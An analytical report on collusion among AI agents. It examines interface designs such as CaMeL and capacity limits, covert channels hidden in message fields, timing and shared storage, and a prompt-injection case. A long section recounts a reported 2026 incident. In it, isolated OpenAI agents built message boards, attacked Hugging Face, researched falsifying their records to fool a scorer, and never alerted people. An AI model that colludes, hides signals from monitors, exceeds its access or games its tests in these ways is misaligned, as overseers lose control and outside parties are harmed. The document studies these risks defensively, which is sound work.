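Idowu and colleagues recommend that the team that tunes agents for performance not also set the thresholds for detecting collusion. Many companies would break this governance rule without noticing. In the plant, the manager responsible for on-time deliveries shouldn't decide how the company scores its inspectors.

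### Twenty planted plots

An experiment could test the most important question, whether modules decide independently to report. Researchers would run a simulated plant with 51 modules, have one invite the other 50 to hide a fault, and count the reports in each run. The average count wouldn't be enough to settle the question, because if each of the 50 reports with probability 0.05, the average is 2.5 reports per run whether they decide independently or always decide alike.

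The two cases differ in how the reports are spread across runs. Over 20 runs, independent modules would leave one or two plots unreported. Modules that always decide alike would typically leave 19 unreported, and all 50 would report the other one. The researchers could repeat this with one model, several models from one developer, and models from several developers to learn how much independence a company gains by paying for different models.

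They should also vary the modules' reasons to collude. One group would get instructions to maximise its own score, a second to do its job well, and a third to do its job well and not hide faults. If collusion nearly vanished when modules had no score to protect, the company could prevent most of it by writing better instructions. If a few models still colluded without such a reason, they would be the ones Yudkowsky has in mind, and rewarding informers would be a poor defence against them.

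Some of these trials would have to run in working plants, where the modules have less reason to think they are in a game. An auditor could invite modules to do something harmless, such as leaving a spare part unrecorded, and see which accept, which refuse and which tell the quality unit. The company would need to repeat the trials whenever it changed a model, since Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 would have given it opposite answers within about two months.

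## Whether modules can be limited to information that people designed

A new model may be more inclined to collude than the one it replaces, but the company can run it behind the same interface. If that interface passes only information that people designed, explicit collusion becomes harder however inclined the new model is to collude. Tacit collusion needs no messages, so an interface does much less to prevent it.

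### One message and its checks

Suppose the scheduling module needs lactose for batch 412. It can send the purchasing module a request with four fields and nothing else.

| Field | Permitted values | This request |
|---|---|---|
| Material | One of 50 on an approved list | Lactose |
| Quantity | 1 to 1,000 kg, in whole kilograms | 600 |
| Needed by | Any of the next 60 days | 3 February |
| Batch | Any batch on the calendar | 412 |

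An ordinary program between the two modules checks each request. It rejects 600.5 kg, a date last week or the word "urgent", because none of these is a permitted value. It can also check a request against other records, and reject 600 kg if the recipe for batch 412 calls for only 200 kg. *MASBench* (2026), a test of cooperating agents, uses similar checks to reject invented quantities and unsupported claims about warehouse space. The program then attaches a record of which module sent the request, when, and from which version of the calendar. Since the module can't write this record, it can't disguise its request as another module's.

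The purchasing module receives the request and current stock levels, places an order, and keeps no memory of either input. The list of unpaid orders is stored in a database, like the calendar. Statelessness also makes auditors' reruns more informative. If the same inputs give an answer that differs by more than the model's normal randomness, something outside those inputs affected it.

Large websites already work much like this, with many small services that each accept a fixed list of requests. Many of these services keep no memory, so any copy can answer any request. Standards for AI agents are moving in the same direction. In July 2026, Model Context Protocol (2026), a standard for connecting agents to tools, became stateless, mainly to make large deployments simpler. The Agentic AI Foundation points out that under the old version, a customer's shopping cart could be tied to a session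 that the individual messages didn't show. Under the new version, a service that needs to remember a cart gives the agent an explicit reference, which the agent sends back as an ordinary argument. An auditor can see the reference but still has to look up what it refers to.

Hyland and colleagues make the same comparison with software services, but warn that agents can plan, adapt and respond strategically to incentives. An agent might therefore find a second use for a message's quantity field, which would never happen with an ordinary stock-control service. Typical agent messages are also much less restricted than the lactose request. The format in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) has fixed fields for the sender, the receiver and one of eight message types, but the content is free text. The fixed fields help programs deliver the message but don't limit what it can convey.

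### CaMeL, a working example

Debenedetti and colleagues built CaMeL in 2025 to stop prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that an agent will read. Willison (2025) explains the design, which builds on his own earlier design, in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*.

Suppose a manager asks the plant's system to order lactose from supplier 7 at the price in its latest email. A "privileged" LLM reads only the manager's request and writes a short program to fetch the email, extract the price and place the order. A "quarantined" LLM reads the email and returns the price. It has no tools, so an instruction hidden in the email can't make it order anything. An ordinary interpreter runs the program and tracks where each value came from. Before every action, it applies rules that people wrote, such as asking the manager before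 paying into an account whose number came from an email. Willison's earlier design lacked this tracking, so an attacker could supply a false address and redirect the result without changing the plan.

CaMeL gives strong protection, but it completes fewer tasks and uses more tokens. *SecureClaw* (2026) reran it on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, banking and travel tasks. None of 629 attacks succeeded, but CaMeL completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks, while the paper's own system completed 59. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) reports that the median task took about 2.8 times as many input tokens with CaMeL as without protection. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) reports that switching on CaMeL's rules halved the number of banking tasks it completed.

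Giving each agent its own CaMeL doesn't protect a whole system, as Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, demonstrated. Their orchestrator had a database of job applicants summarised and pasted the summary into its instructions to a notification agent. The summary contained a hidden command, which the notification agent obeyed because it came from the orchestrator, and the applicants' details went to a stranger. Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, puts instructions and data in separate fields, and its interpreter refuses any instruction that contains something a tool returned. Averaged over five models, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without protection, 0.2% with separate CaMeLs and never with multi-CaMeL. (Two older models accounted for nearly all of the 12.9%.)

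They also measured how these designs affected performance on industrial maintenance tasks, such as finding which of a chiller's sensors might reveal an overheating compressor. Separate CaMeLs lowered the success rate by 21.6 percentage points on average, but by only 13.4 for the two strongest models. Multi-CaMeL lowered it by another 3.2 points on average and 0.85 for those two. This is modest evidence against Ngo's expectation that human-designed interfaces will become less competitive as models improve. Most failures happened because the planner had to commit to a plan before seeing any data. For example, if supplier 7's email offered a substitute for lactose, a planner that hadn't foreseen this would have no step for dealing with it.

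Other successors have stricter checks. Garby and colleagues built an agent whose data tracking is supported by machine-checked proofs. It completed about twice as many banking tasks as CaMeL did with its rules on, and resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks. *Controlled Autonomy for Agentic AI* (2026) describes CaMeLoT, which checks an entire plan before any tool runs, so it could reject a plan that places an order before the manager approves it.

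CaMeL's defence against outsiders gives only partial protection against collusion. Its designers assumed that the planner was honest and that the danger came from text written by strangers. A colluding module is already inside the system, where other modules accept its messages as legitimate, and a record of their origin would correctly list a trusted module. If the planner were colluding, CaMeL would run its program unless a rule forbade one of the steps.

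Ordinary software, which has no aims of its own, can still limit what each model can read, send and do. *Taming AI Agents with seL4* (2026) moves enforcement of these limits into the kernel, the core of the operating system, and tests it against a script that simulates an attacker in full control of the agent. That assumption is about right for a colluding module. *Bounded Agents* (2026) enforces limits on what one agent can delegate to another, which lowers performance by 8.6 percentage points when people can approve some of the blocked actions. Under either approach, a module can still choose among the messages that the limits allow.

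### The spare room in a quantity field

Lactose comes in 10 kg sacks, so the purchasing module needs only 100 of the 1,000 quantities that the scheduling module can send. Any number from 591 to 600 results in an order for 60 sacks, so the choice among those ten numbers can carry log₂ 10, or about 3.3, extra bits. If the scheduling module sent one request a minute, it could send 1,440 × 3.32 ≈ 4,780 extra bits a day, or about 600 bytes, which is enough for a hundred words of English.

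The checking program can remove this slack by rounding every quantity up to a whole sack, without harming the plant. The 100 remaining values can still carry up to 6.6 bits (log₂ 100), and the plant needs some of that. An ordinary program could calculate the quantity from the calendar, leaving the module nothing to choose. If one delivery of 60 sacks and two of 30 are equally good, the module could list both and a program could pick one at random. *Don't Judge an Agent by Its Messages* (Pandey, Duttagupta and colleagues, 2026) found that converting messages to a standard form preserved every decision the receiver made and limited what each message could reveal about an unrelated yes-or-no fact to 0.028 bits. At one message a minute, that would be at most about 40 bits a day.

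*Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills* (2026) gives a general upper limit on how much information a message can carry. If an interface permits *D* different messages, each one carries at most log₂(*D* + 1) bits, where the extra 1 stands for a rejected message. Unlike most safeguards, this limit holds however intelligent the sender is. It applies only to the contents of messages, and a sender could also encode information in their timing, so the company should release them at fixed times.

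The danger of 600 bytes a day depends on what a module could do with them. At that rate, copying out a model with 100 gigabytes of parameters would take about 460,000 years. But a colluding inspection module might need only one bit, indicating whether the quality unit will retest tonight's batch.

In *A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem*, Schroeder de Witt (2026) develops this objection from a puzzle the computer scientist Butler Lampson published in 1973. A program processes a customer's confidential data and sends a bill to the program's owner, and the exact amount of the bill could reveal some of the data. Lampson suggested reducing how much information such a channel can carry if it can't be removed. Schroeder de Witt replies that a strategic sender will use whatever capacity remains to send the most damaging fact. Limiting capacity therefore limits harm only if the sender isn't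 strategic, if the sender and receiver have no shared understanding of which fact matters, or if the channel is too small even for that fact.

The objection is sound, but capacity limits are still very useful. They prevent modules from sending each other long plans, stolen recipes or copies of themselves, so the company has fewer harms to prevent in other ways.

### What a spare bit needs in order to do harm

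A spare bit is harmless unless the receiver knows what it means. In *Emergence, Not Bandwidth* (2026), when small agents trained separately, they developed codes that other agents couldn't read. LLMs have far more in common because they learn from much of the same text, and copies of one model differ only in their instructions and inputs. In *Who Else Is In?* (Kaushik, Sivaprasad and colleagues, 2026), some models told to find a hidden partner succeeded in open conversation, and monitors missed many cases. Those models could write freely to each other, so the result applies more to free text than to four-field messages.

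Hidden information can also do harm only if the receiver can act on it. A purchasing module that can order only approved materials, within a budget, can't do much with a secret about inspection. The company can therefore decide which links to restrict most by looking at what each receiver is allowed to do. The link into quality inspection should have the strictest interface in the plant, because a batch ships when the inspection module accepts it.

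Finally, the modules need an incentive to cooperate. *Agents That Model Agents* (2026) applies a result from game theory that once two agents' aims differ by enough, the receiver can't rely on anything the sender chooses to tell it, so the channel carries no usable information, whatever its capacity. This supports giving modules opposed jobs, but doing so would also make useful messages unreliable. If the scheduling module gained by exaggerating its need for lactose, the purchasing module would have to ignore its requests or get the figures from the calendar.

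### Fixed fields, free language and internal states

Fixed fields can work well if designers choose the right ones. *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* (Chu and Shen, 2026) gives an example in which one agent knows which of two connectors a customer ordered and another knows which one arrived. If each sends only its estimate of the probability that they match, both send 50% and learn nothing, whereas sending the connector types settles the question. In a fuller version of the task, combining the agents' probabilities gave 44 right answers out of 60, and sending the specifications gave 60. Chu and Shen also tested a task in which one agent held a table and the other knew which entry mattered. With messages limited to 64 tokens, the agents got 100 answers out of 100 right when the second agent first asked for the entry, compared with 74 when the first agent sent as much of the table as would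 fit. So the plant's maintenance module should send vibration readings, which people can also check, instead of its confidence in a press, and the scheduling module should be able to ask for a particular reading.

Agents still often do better with free text than with fixed fields. In *CypherMAS* (Kostromin, Sakhovskiy and Budennyy, 2026), 25 agents passed coded messages to whichever agent could decode them, and most of the 11 models did better with free text. When the agents formed a chain, Qwen3.8-27B succeeded 55% of the time with fixed fields and 96% with free text. Gemma4-31B did better with fixed fields when the agents formed a ring, succeeding 89% of the time, compared with 77% for free text. Tuning the agents' instructions may recover some of what fixed fields lose, since *MAS-PromptBench* (2026) found that such tuning helped more when messages had a stricter format.

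Models can also skip words and exchange the numbers they compute internally. According to *Beyond tokens* (Liu, 2026), one token can convey at most about 17 bits, while one internal state has room for more than 40,000. *Enabling Agents to Communicate Entirely in Latent Space* (2025) reports that such exchanges cut communication time by a factor of up to 24. In *Latent Cache Flow* (Rossi, Raghunath and Wu, 2026), they were 8.5 times as fast as text, with more accurate answers in early experiments.

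But much of the apparent benefit of sending internal states may not come from what the sender worked out. In *When Does Latent Communication Pay?*, Cheng, Das and Ramnath (2026) replaced the internal states that one model sent another with states from a different problem. When the receiver needed a fact that only the sender had, their main model answered 100% of questions correctly with the right states and about 24% with states that lacked the fact, which is close to guessing among four options. On standard mathematics and science tests, which the receiver could attempt alone, swapping the states changed accuracy by less than 2.8 percentage points.

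| Form of message | Most that it can carry | Main advantage | What an engineer can read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed fields | About 21 bits in the plant's maintenance message | Programs can check every value | Everything the fields were designed to mean |
| Free language | About 1,100 bits in 64 tokens, by the estimate in *StateBridge* (2026) | Covers events nobody foresaw | The words, but perhaps not all they convey |
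| Internal states | Over 40,000 bits in one state | Speed | Almost nothing without special tools |

Liu reports that researchers have largely settled on using language for final answers and internal states for messages between agents. This arrangement would suit the plant poorly, because explicit collusion would happen in those messages. The plant also has little need for the extra speed, since a press takes four hours to change over.

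### The environment is also an interface

Modules can communicate through anything that one can change and another can observe, even if designers never intended it as a channel. Designers might reduce the plant's thirty possible one-way links to eight or nine, but a database that all six modules can read and write would restore all thirty. In July 2026, OpenAI's isolated agents used a store of software packages as a message board. In *Frontier LLM Agents Voluntarily Communicate (Similar to Human Social Learning)* (2026), stronger models tended to post more on a message board that nobody had told them to use.

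Storage is the easiest of these channels to restrict. The company can give each module its own storage area and have an ordinary program copy approved fields between these areas. Modules should be able to write to the logs but not read them, since the logs are for the quality unit. That could make it harder for a module to diagnose its own errors, so the company might return selected entries in a fixed format. Multi-CaMeL doesn't yet cover shared storage, which Peters-Gill and colleagues leave for future work.

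Prices are harder to restrict. Large orders from the purchasing module can raise the price of lactose, and any module that reads market prices will detect the change. The company could give its modules weekly average prices, much as it might delay shared results to make collusion harder, but they would then respond more slowly to a real shortage.

The tablets also carry information. The process design module's recipe affects their colour, thickness and surface, and the inspection module has to look at them. No interface can remove this channel without stopping inspection. The best protection is the small image classifier, which can't understand a message. The classifier might still make mistakes that a recipe could exploit, so staff should also test some accepted tablets in the laboratory.

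### Swapping equally good messages

Researchers could test an interface by adapting Cheng and colleagues' method of swapping what one model sends another. They would set up a simulated plant, give two modules a reason to collude, and replace some of their messages with ones that served the plant equally well, such as two deliveries of 30 sacks instead of one of 60. If the receiver then made different decisions about anything except deliveries, the original message had probably carried a hidden signal.

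They should run the test with free text, with fixed fields, and with fixed fields plus rounding and random choice among equally good options. They should also compare copies of one model with models from different developers, and record how much harm each pair does and how many bits get through. Regulators could require rounding and random choice as a simple safeguard if these ended the harm even between copies. If a single bit still let through a bad batch, the company would have to rely on limiting what the receiver could do.

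The modules' stored notes also need testing. Researchers could stop a job halfway and have a different model finish it from the same notes. If the new model did much worse than an equally capable one that had worked on the job from the start, the notes might contain something that only the original model could read.

A simulation contains only the channels its programmers thought to include, so an interface that passed there could still fail in a factory. Auditors would have to repeat the swaps on a working production line, with real databases, suppliers and tablets.

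## What happened when OpenAI's isolated agents found a way to communicate

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents colluded explicitly after finding a communication channel that the designers of a real system had overlooked. The company was testing tens of thousands of agents on computer security tasks, each in its own closed environment. About 1,200 of them discovered each other through a shared service and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in five days. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

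On 26 August, OpenAI published a technical report on its own investigation, and Wijk and colleagues published a separate account. Their group included two people from METR, which evaluates AI systems, and one working with Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They spent six days at OpenAI, mostly between 7 and 13 July, studying how the agents behaved. They had about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' reasoning before they acted (their chains of thought). Many were millions of tokens long, so the investigators had GPT-5.6 Sol read most of the material. Agents running that model had taken part in the attack, and it tended to adopt the perspective of whichever agent it was reviewing. The investigators can't rule out that it misled them, so their counts of messages are more reliable than their findings about motives.

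### From a missing file to an attack

The communication began two months earlier, on 12 May, when an agent in training needed a protein database file that it couldn't reach. It guessed that an agent elsewhere might have the file, so it left a note in the service that OpenAI's agents use to install software packages: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" The next day, other agents found such notes and began leaving their own.

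OpenAI had several chances to stop this. By late May an internal team had seen agents posting notes and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a security alert led staff to agents using the service as a message board, and on-call staff advised that the test could continue. On 4 July the agents' traffic took the service down. OpenAI rebuilt it, which erased the messages, and restarted its security tests on 7 July. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response still didn't know that the board existed or understand why it mattered. By the next day agents had found another part of the service where they could leave text.

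These agents were working on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must use a specified flaw in a program to retrieve a secret string called a flag. OpenAI had switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability. On 10 July one agent found working Hugging Face logins that somebody had exposed on the internet, and posted them to the board. The next morning the same agent found a weakness in Hugging Face's systems, and hundreds of others stopped what they were doing to join in. More than 90% of the 533 agents active on the board at the time took part. They ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production machines and copied four private code repositories.

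Many agents, including all the main coordinators of the attack, had stopped running by early 12 July, for reasons the investigators couldn't determine. Hugging Face shut out the rest on 13 July and announced the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI didn't link the break-in to its own agents until 20 July, after other agents had set off an alert by attacking OpenAI's infrastructure.

### Impossible tasks and an examiner that didn't exist

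ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30–40% of its programs can't be exploited through the specified flaw, which they didn't intend. Agents given these programs had no legitimate way to pass, and many looked for a way to cheat. A general method of cheating would help all of them.

Within hours the agents had worked out how to produce the flag for any task. But they had read the research paper about the benchmark and concluded that a scorer would read their transcripts and fail any agent that hadn't used the intended flaw. They spent days trying to deceive this scorer, which didn't exist. They could have submitted the flags and received full marks. Wijk and colleagues think the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked.

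The agents expected scrutiny and responded by researching how to falsify their records, which is evidence against the idea that modules will behave well if they expect to be checked. In at least 96 transcripts, agents successfully tested falsification on a small scale, though the investigators found no case in which an agent used it to conceal anything important. The agents showed no interest in hiding their chains of thought, which is why the investigators know so much about their motives.

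An agent with an impossible task started the main board by asking for help. About ten hours later, another agent arrived with the same task and a much larger computing budget, and the first agent handed over its notes. The newcomer became an orchestrator for the group, although OpenAI had not supplied one. It set up several lines of research and sent out hundreds of assignments, about a tenth of all those on the board while it was active. Of 30 agents that the investigators sampled, 9 had received work that traced back to the newcomer.

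The agents also developed rules for reserving shared equipment and vetoing risky plans, though the rules didn't always work. One agent gave the others about 40 seconds to object to a plan, heard nothing and went ahead.

Some experiments required an agent to risk failing its own task. For example, an agent had to submit an answer and end its run so that the others could learn what the scorer did next. The coordinator appointed recruiters to find agents with little computing budget left. Many volunteers thought they had little to lose, because they had already seen the flag and expected the examiner to fail them anyway. One agent with a very large budget hesitated, and concluded "Sacrifice rational" only after others pressed it to go ahead.

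The agents taking risks for the group were those closest to the end of their runs, whereas cartel theory predicts that cooperation breaks down near a known end. Wijk and colleagues saw only a few explicit trades of favours and didn't notice agents benefiting from others' work without contributing. A company therefore can't assume that modules with no future rewards to protect will refuse to cooperate. Training can instil a habit of helping other agents, and that habit may be enough to make them cooperate.

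### Why agents joined and none raised the alarm

The investigators had an AI system sort the reasoning of 100 agents by motive. These agents had joined the attack during its busiest hour for recruitment. An agent could have more than one motive, and nobody had time to check the results in detail.

| Motive in the agent's reasoning | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Learn about the scorer or gain access to it | 97 |
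| Find solutions or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Obtain shared infrastructure or logins | 66 |
| Explore whatever turned up | 44 |
| Carry out another agent's assignment, or a share of the work | 25 |
| Reset the program they were supposed to attack | 25 |
| Help other agents | 21 |

Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task, and some questioned whether it was ethical, but this rarely stopped them. One agent reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Another refused to take part because it considered the activity malicious. One agent asked the board whether it could email a dataset's owner from an account it had broken into. A second agent vetoed the idea as social engineering, and the first obeyed. The agents could restrain each other, but they treated the board as the authority instead of asking a person.

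Across all the transcripts, between three and six agents considered warning people, but none did. One thought that reporting exposed logins wasn't its job, and others saw no obvious way to contact anyone and didn't look for one.

This silence would have been unlikely if each agent had decided independently and been even slightly willing to report. The table compares that case with one in which all the agents running the same model make the same decision.

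| Chance that an agent reports | Chance of silence if 1,200 decide independently | Chance of silence if each of the two models decides as one |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | Practically zero | 90% |
| 1% | About 1 in 170,000 | 98% |
| 0.25% | 5% | 99.5% |
| 0.1% | 30% | 99.8% |

Either each agent had less than about a 1 in 400 chance of reporting, or the agents' decisions were strongly linked. One incident isn't enough to tell which explanation is right, and both may be true. Fewer than 1 agent in 200 considered reporting, which suggests that very few were willing to report in the first place.

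Albergotti (2026), in *Humans can't fight AI with AI*, treats the incident as a failed test of the hope that people could use AI to counter rogue AI. The incident is a good reason not to expect agents to report one another unprompted. But OpenAI had not assigned any of these agents to watch the others, so it is weak evidence about critics that are assigned to watch other agents and can report directly to staff.

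### What OpenAI found about the causes

OpenAI found that 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the board were among the 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks (22%) that no model had ever solved. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one, since (0.93/198) ÷ (0.07/700) ≈ 47. Some of the 198 may be very hard rather than hopeless, but the pattern is strong enough to make hopeless tasks a likely main cause.

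Agents were also more likely to use the board when OpenAI let them reason for longer. Some were allowed far more reasoning than OpenAI's products permit, and many ran for days. The effect of longer reasoning is hard to separate from that of task difficulty, because an agent that solves its task quickly has no reason to look for help. Still, a module that must stop after a minute has much less opportunity to discover other modules.

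The remaining cause was training. About 95% of the agents ran an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. OpenAI gives its models an official tool for collaboration, but in training they sometimes improvised channels even when that tool was off. Some of this behaviour earned rewards, which reinforced it. OpenAI reviewed one of the research model's training runs and found that the overall rate of unauthorised communication had stayed roughly level, but serious cases, such as sharing data that other agents weren't supposed to have, had risen sharply. The model had also been in training while the earlier message board was active.

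This illustrates the difference between narrow instructions and a narrow model. The test environment was supposed to make each agent work alone, but the model had already learned that working with others helps.

### Drexler's conditions against a real case

Drexler's list pairs six conditions that help collusion with six that disrupt it. The incident met five of the six that help.

| Helps collusion | In the incident | Disrupts collusion | In the incident |
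|---|---|---|---|
| Few participants | No, there were about 1,200 | Many participants | Yes, but this didn't prevent collusion |
| Part of the group is enough | Yes, one agent's discovery could serve everyone | One defector ruins the scheme | No, the attack continued after an agent refused |
| Similar histories and aims | Yes, nearly all ran one model and wanted to pass | Different histories, opposed aims | Hardly, there were two models from one developer |
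| Any participant can reach any other | Yes, through the board | Information flows through few channels | Intended, but not achieved |
| Repeated decisions that others can observe | Yes, for several days | One-off decisions, mostly out of sight | No, agents posted their plans and results |
| Everyone knows that these circumstances hold | Largely, because agents could read each other's posts | Participants lack that shared knowledge | Only until they found the board |

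So the incident is roughly what one would expect from Drexler's list, and it doesn't refute the claim that some other design would prevent collusion. The large number of agents may even have helped them, because adding participants makes a scheme easier when one success is enough, though harder when all of them have to cooperate. For example, if each of 1,200 agents has a 1 in 500 chance of making a breakthrough that all can use, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.998¹²⁰⁰, or about 91%.

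The harder problem for Drexler is that one shared service removed three protections at once. The agents were supposed to have no way to communicate with each other, see each other's decisions or know which other agents were present. Designers therefore can't count these protections as separate layers of defence if they all depend on the same barrier.

The agents' similarity probably also made the channel easier to use. Another agent had started a different board about five hours before the main one, and the main board's founder apparently didn't know about it. Two agents also seem to have invented personal mailboxes independently. Agents often understood messages so terse that the investigators expected them to be meaningless without more context. Different models might have taken longer to find each other and agree on conventions, although the GPT-5.6 Sol agents joined in.

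Material that the earlier agents left in the service's storage remained after their runs ended. On 19 July, agents running a different internal model found it and used it to regain administrator access.

These events did not test narrow modules. OpenAI's agents could write programs, run commands and install software, and OpenAI had asked them to break into a computer program. The package service also accepted text that nobody had designed or checked, whereas the medicines plant uses fixed fields. The plant's image classifier could not have written or read a note. The purchasing module is more like OpenAI's agents, and would be even more like them if an engineer gave it a command line and access to a shared package store.

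### Another board on a German wiki

On 4 September, Sydney Von Arx and three colleagues published *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board*. *OpenAI's rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis* (Willison, 2026) recounts that OpenAI's agents had been working on what looked like a test of web research when they began leaving each other answers on a dormant German wiki for software developers. They started in May and made about 13,000 edits in one week in June. When a human moderator deleted their pages, they made backup copies. *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* reports that the agents gave themselves 3,700 names over six weeks, though one agent could have used several.

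OpenAI describes the Hugging Face incident as an outlier that required a rare combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages from other agents. The wiki makes that explanation less convincing, because the agents there used a different channel and their messages suggest that they were short of time, not that their tasks were impossible. OpenAI researchers also told Wijk and colleagues that the models involved had tended to create improvised boards since at least May. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) reports that volunteers have since found more sites where the agents gathered.

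Clark (2026), in *Import AI 472*, expects agents to create their own communication systems more often as they become more capable. That seems plausible, but most of this evidence comes from a single developer, OpenAI, over a few months, so it may partly reflect how OpenAI trained its models.

### Three readings of the incident

Drexler's supporters can call this an engineering failure. OpenAI ran many copies of one model, connected them to one service and appointed no independent critics, all of which it could have done differently. But OpenAI did try to isolate the agents. After the agents compromised the service, OpenAI rebuilt it, and two days later they were communicating through it again. A safe design may well exist, but builders may be unable to tell when they have missed a flaw in their own.

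People who share Yudkowsky's view can cite this case. The designers had to block every channel because the agents needed only one, and no agent informed on the others. These agents were also far less capable than the superintelligences in Yudkowsky's argument. But they cooperated by writing to each other, which is much simpler than the method he describes. Nothing suggests that they worked out one another's code or made binding commitments. They also rarely tried to deceive people, and by 13 July they still hadn't found a general way to fool the scorer. The case is strong evidence that capable copies may cooperate once they can communicate, but much weaker evidence about copies that can't.

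The agents did collude, but much of what went wrong on the human side fits the view that people can lose control without collusion. People saw warning signs in May, June and early July, but the tests still resumed. An informer on 27 June would have told staff about a message board they had already found. Afterwards, people couldn't read the transcripts without help from one of the models involved. According to a Reuters report that Willison quotes, OpenAI officials knew about the German wiki for weeks before the public did, and some investigators met resistance when they wanted to look further. OpenAI denies that its legal team discouraged the investigation.

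### What OpenAI changed

By 25 July OpenAI had stopped all training and use of the research model. It removed the package service from the environment where its research agents run. High-risk agents now have to run in separate virtual machines behind two independent layers of network controls, and OpenAI is isolating, restricting or replacing the services they can still reach. OpenAI now assumes that agents may defeat any single layer, which is sensible because in July one overlooked service let isolated agents communicate.

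OpenAI is also extending automated monitoring of chains of thought across its training runs and tests. If staff receive a severe alert and can't confirm within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the activity. On 27 June, by contrast, staff found the board and let the test continue by default. OpenAI calculates that the new monitor would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. That is encouraging, but the monitor's developers already knew what to look for, and the monitor depends on agents continuing to reason as openly as these did.

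In preliminary tests, the instructions and software that OpenAI uses in its products made agents over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym. That would reduce 700 attackers to about seven. But in July one agent found the logins and then the weakness that drew in hundreds of others, so even seven might be too many if they could reach a shared board.

OpenAI plans to train its models to be more honest about failure, which might help an agent admit that its task is impossible. But its published plan includes no channel for agents to report a broken task or another agent's misconduct. In July, few agents considered warning people, and several of those gave up because they saw no way to do it.
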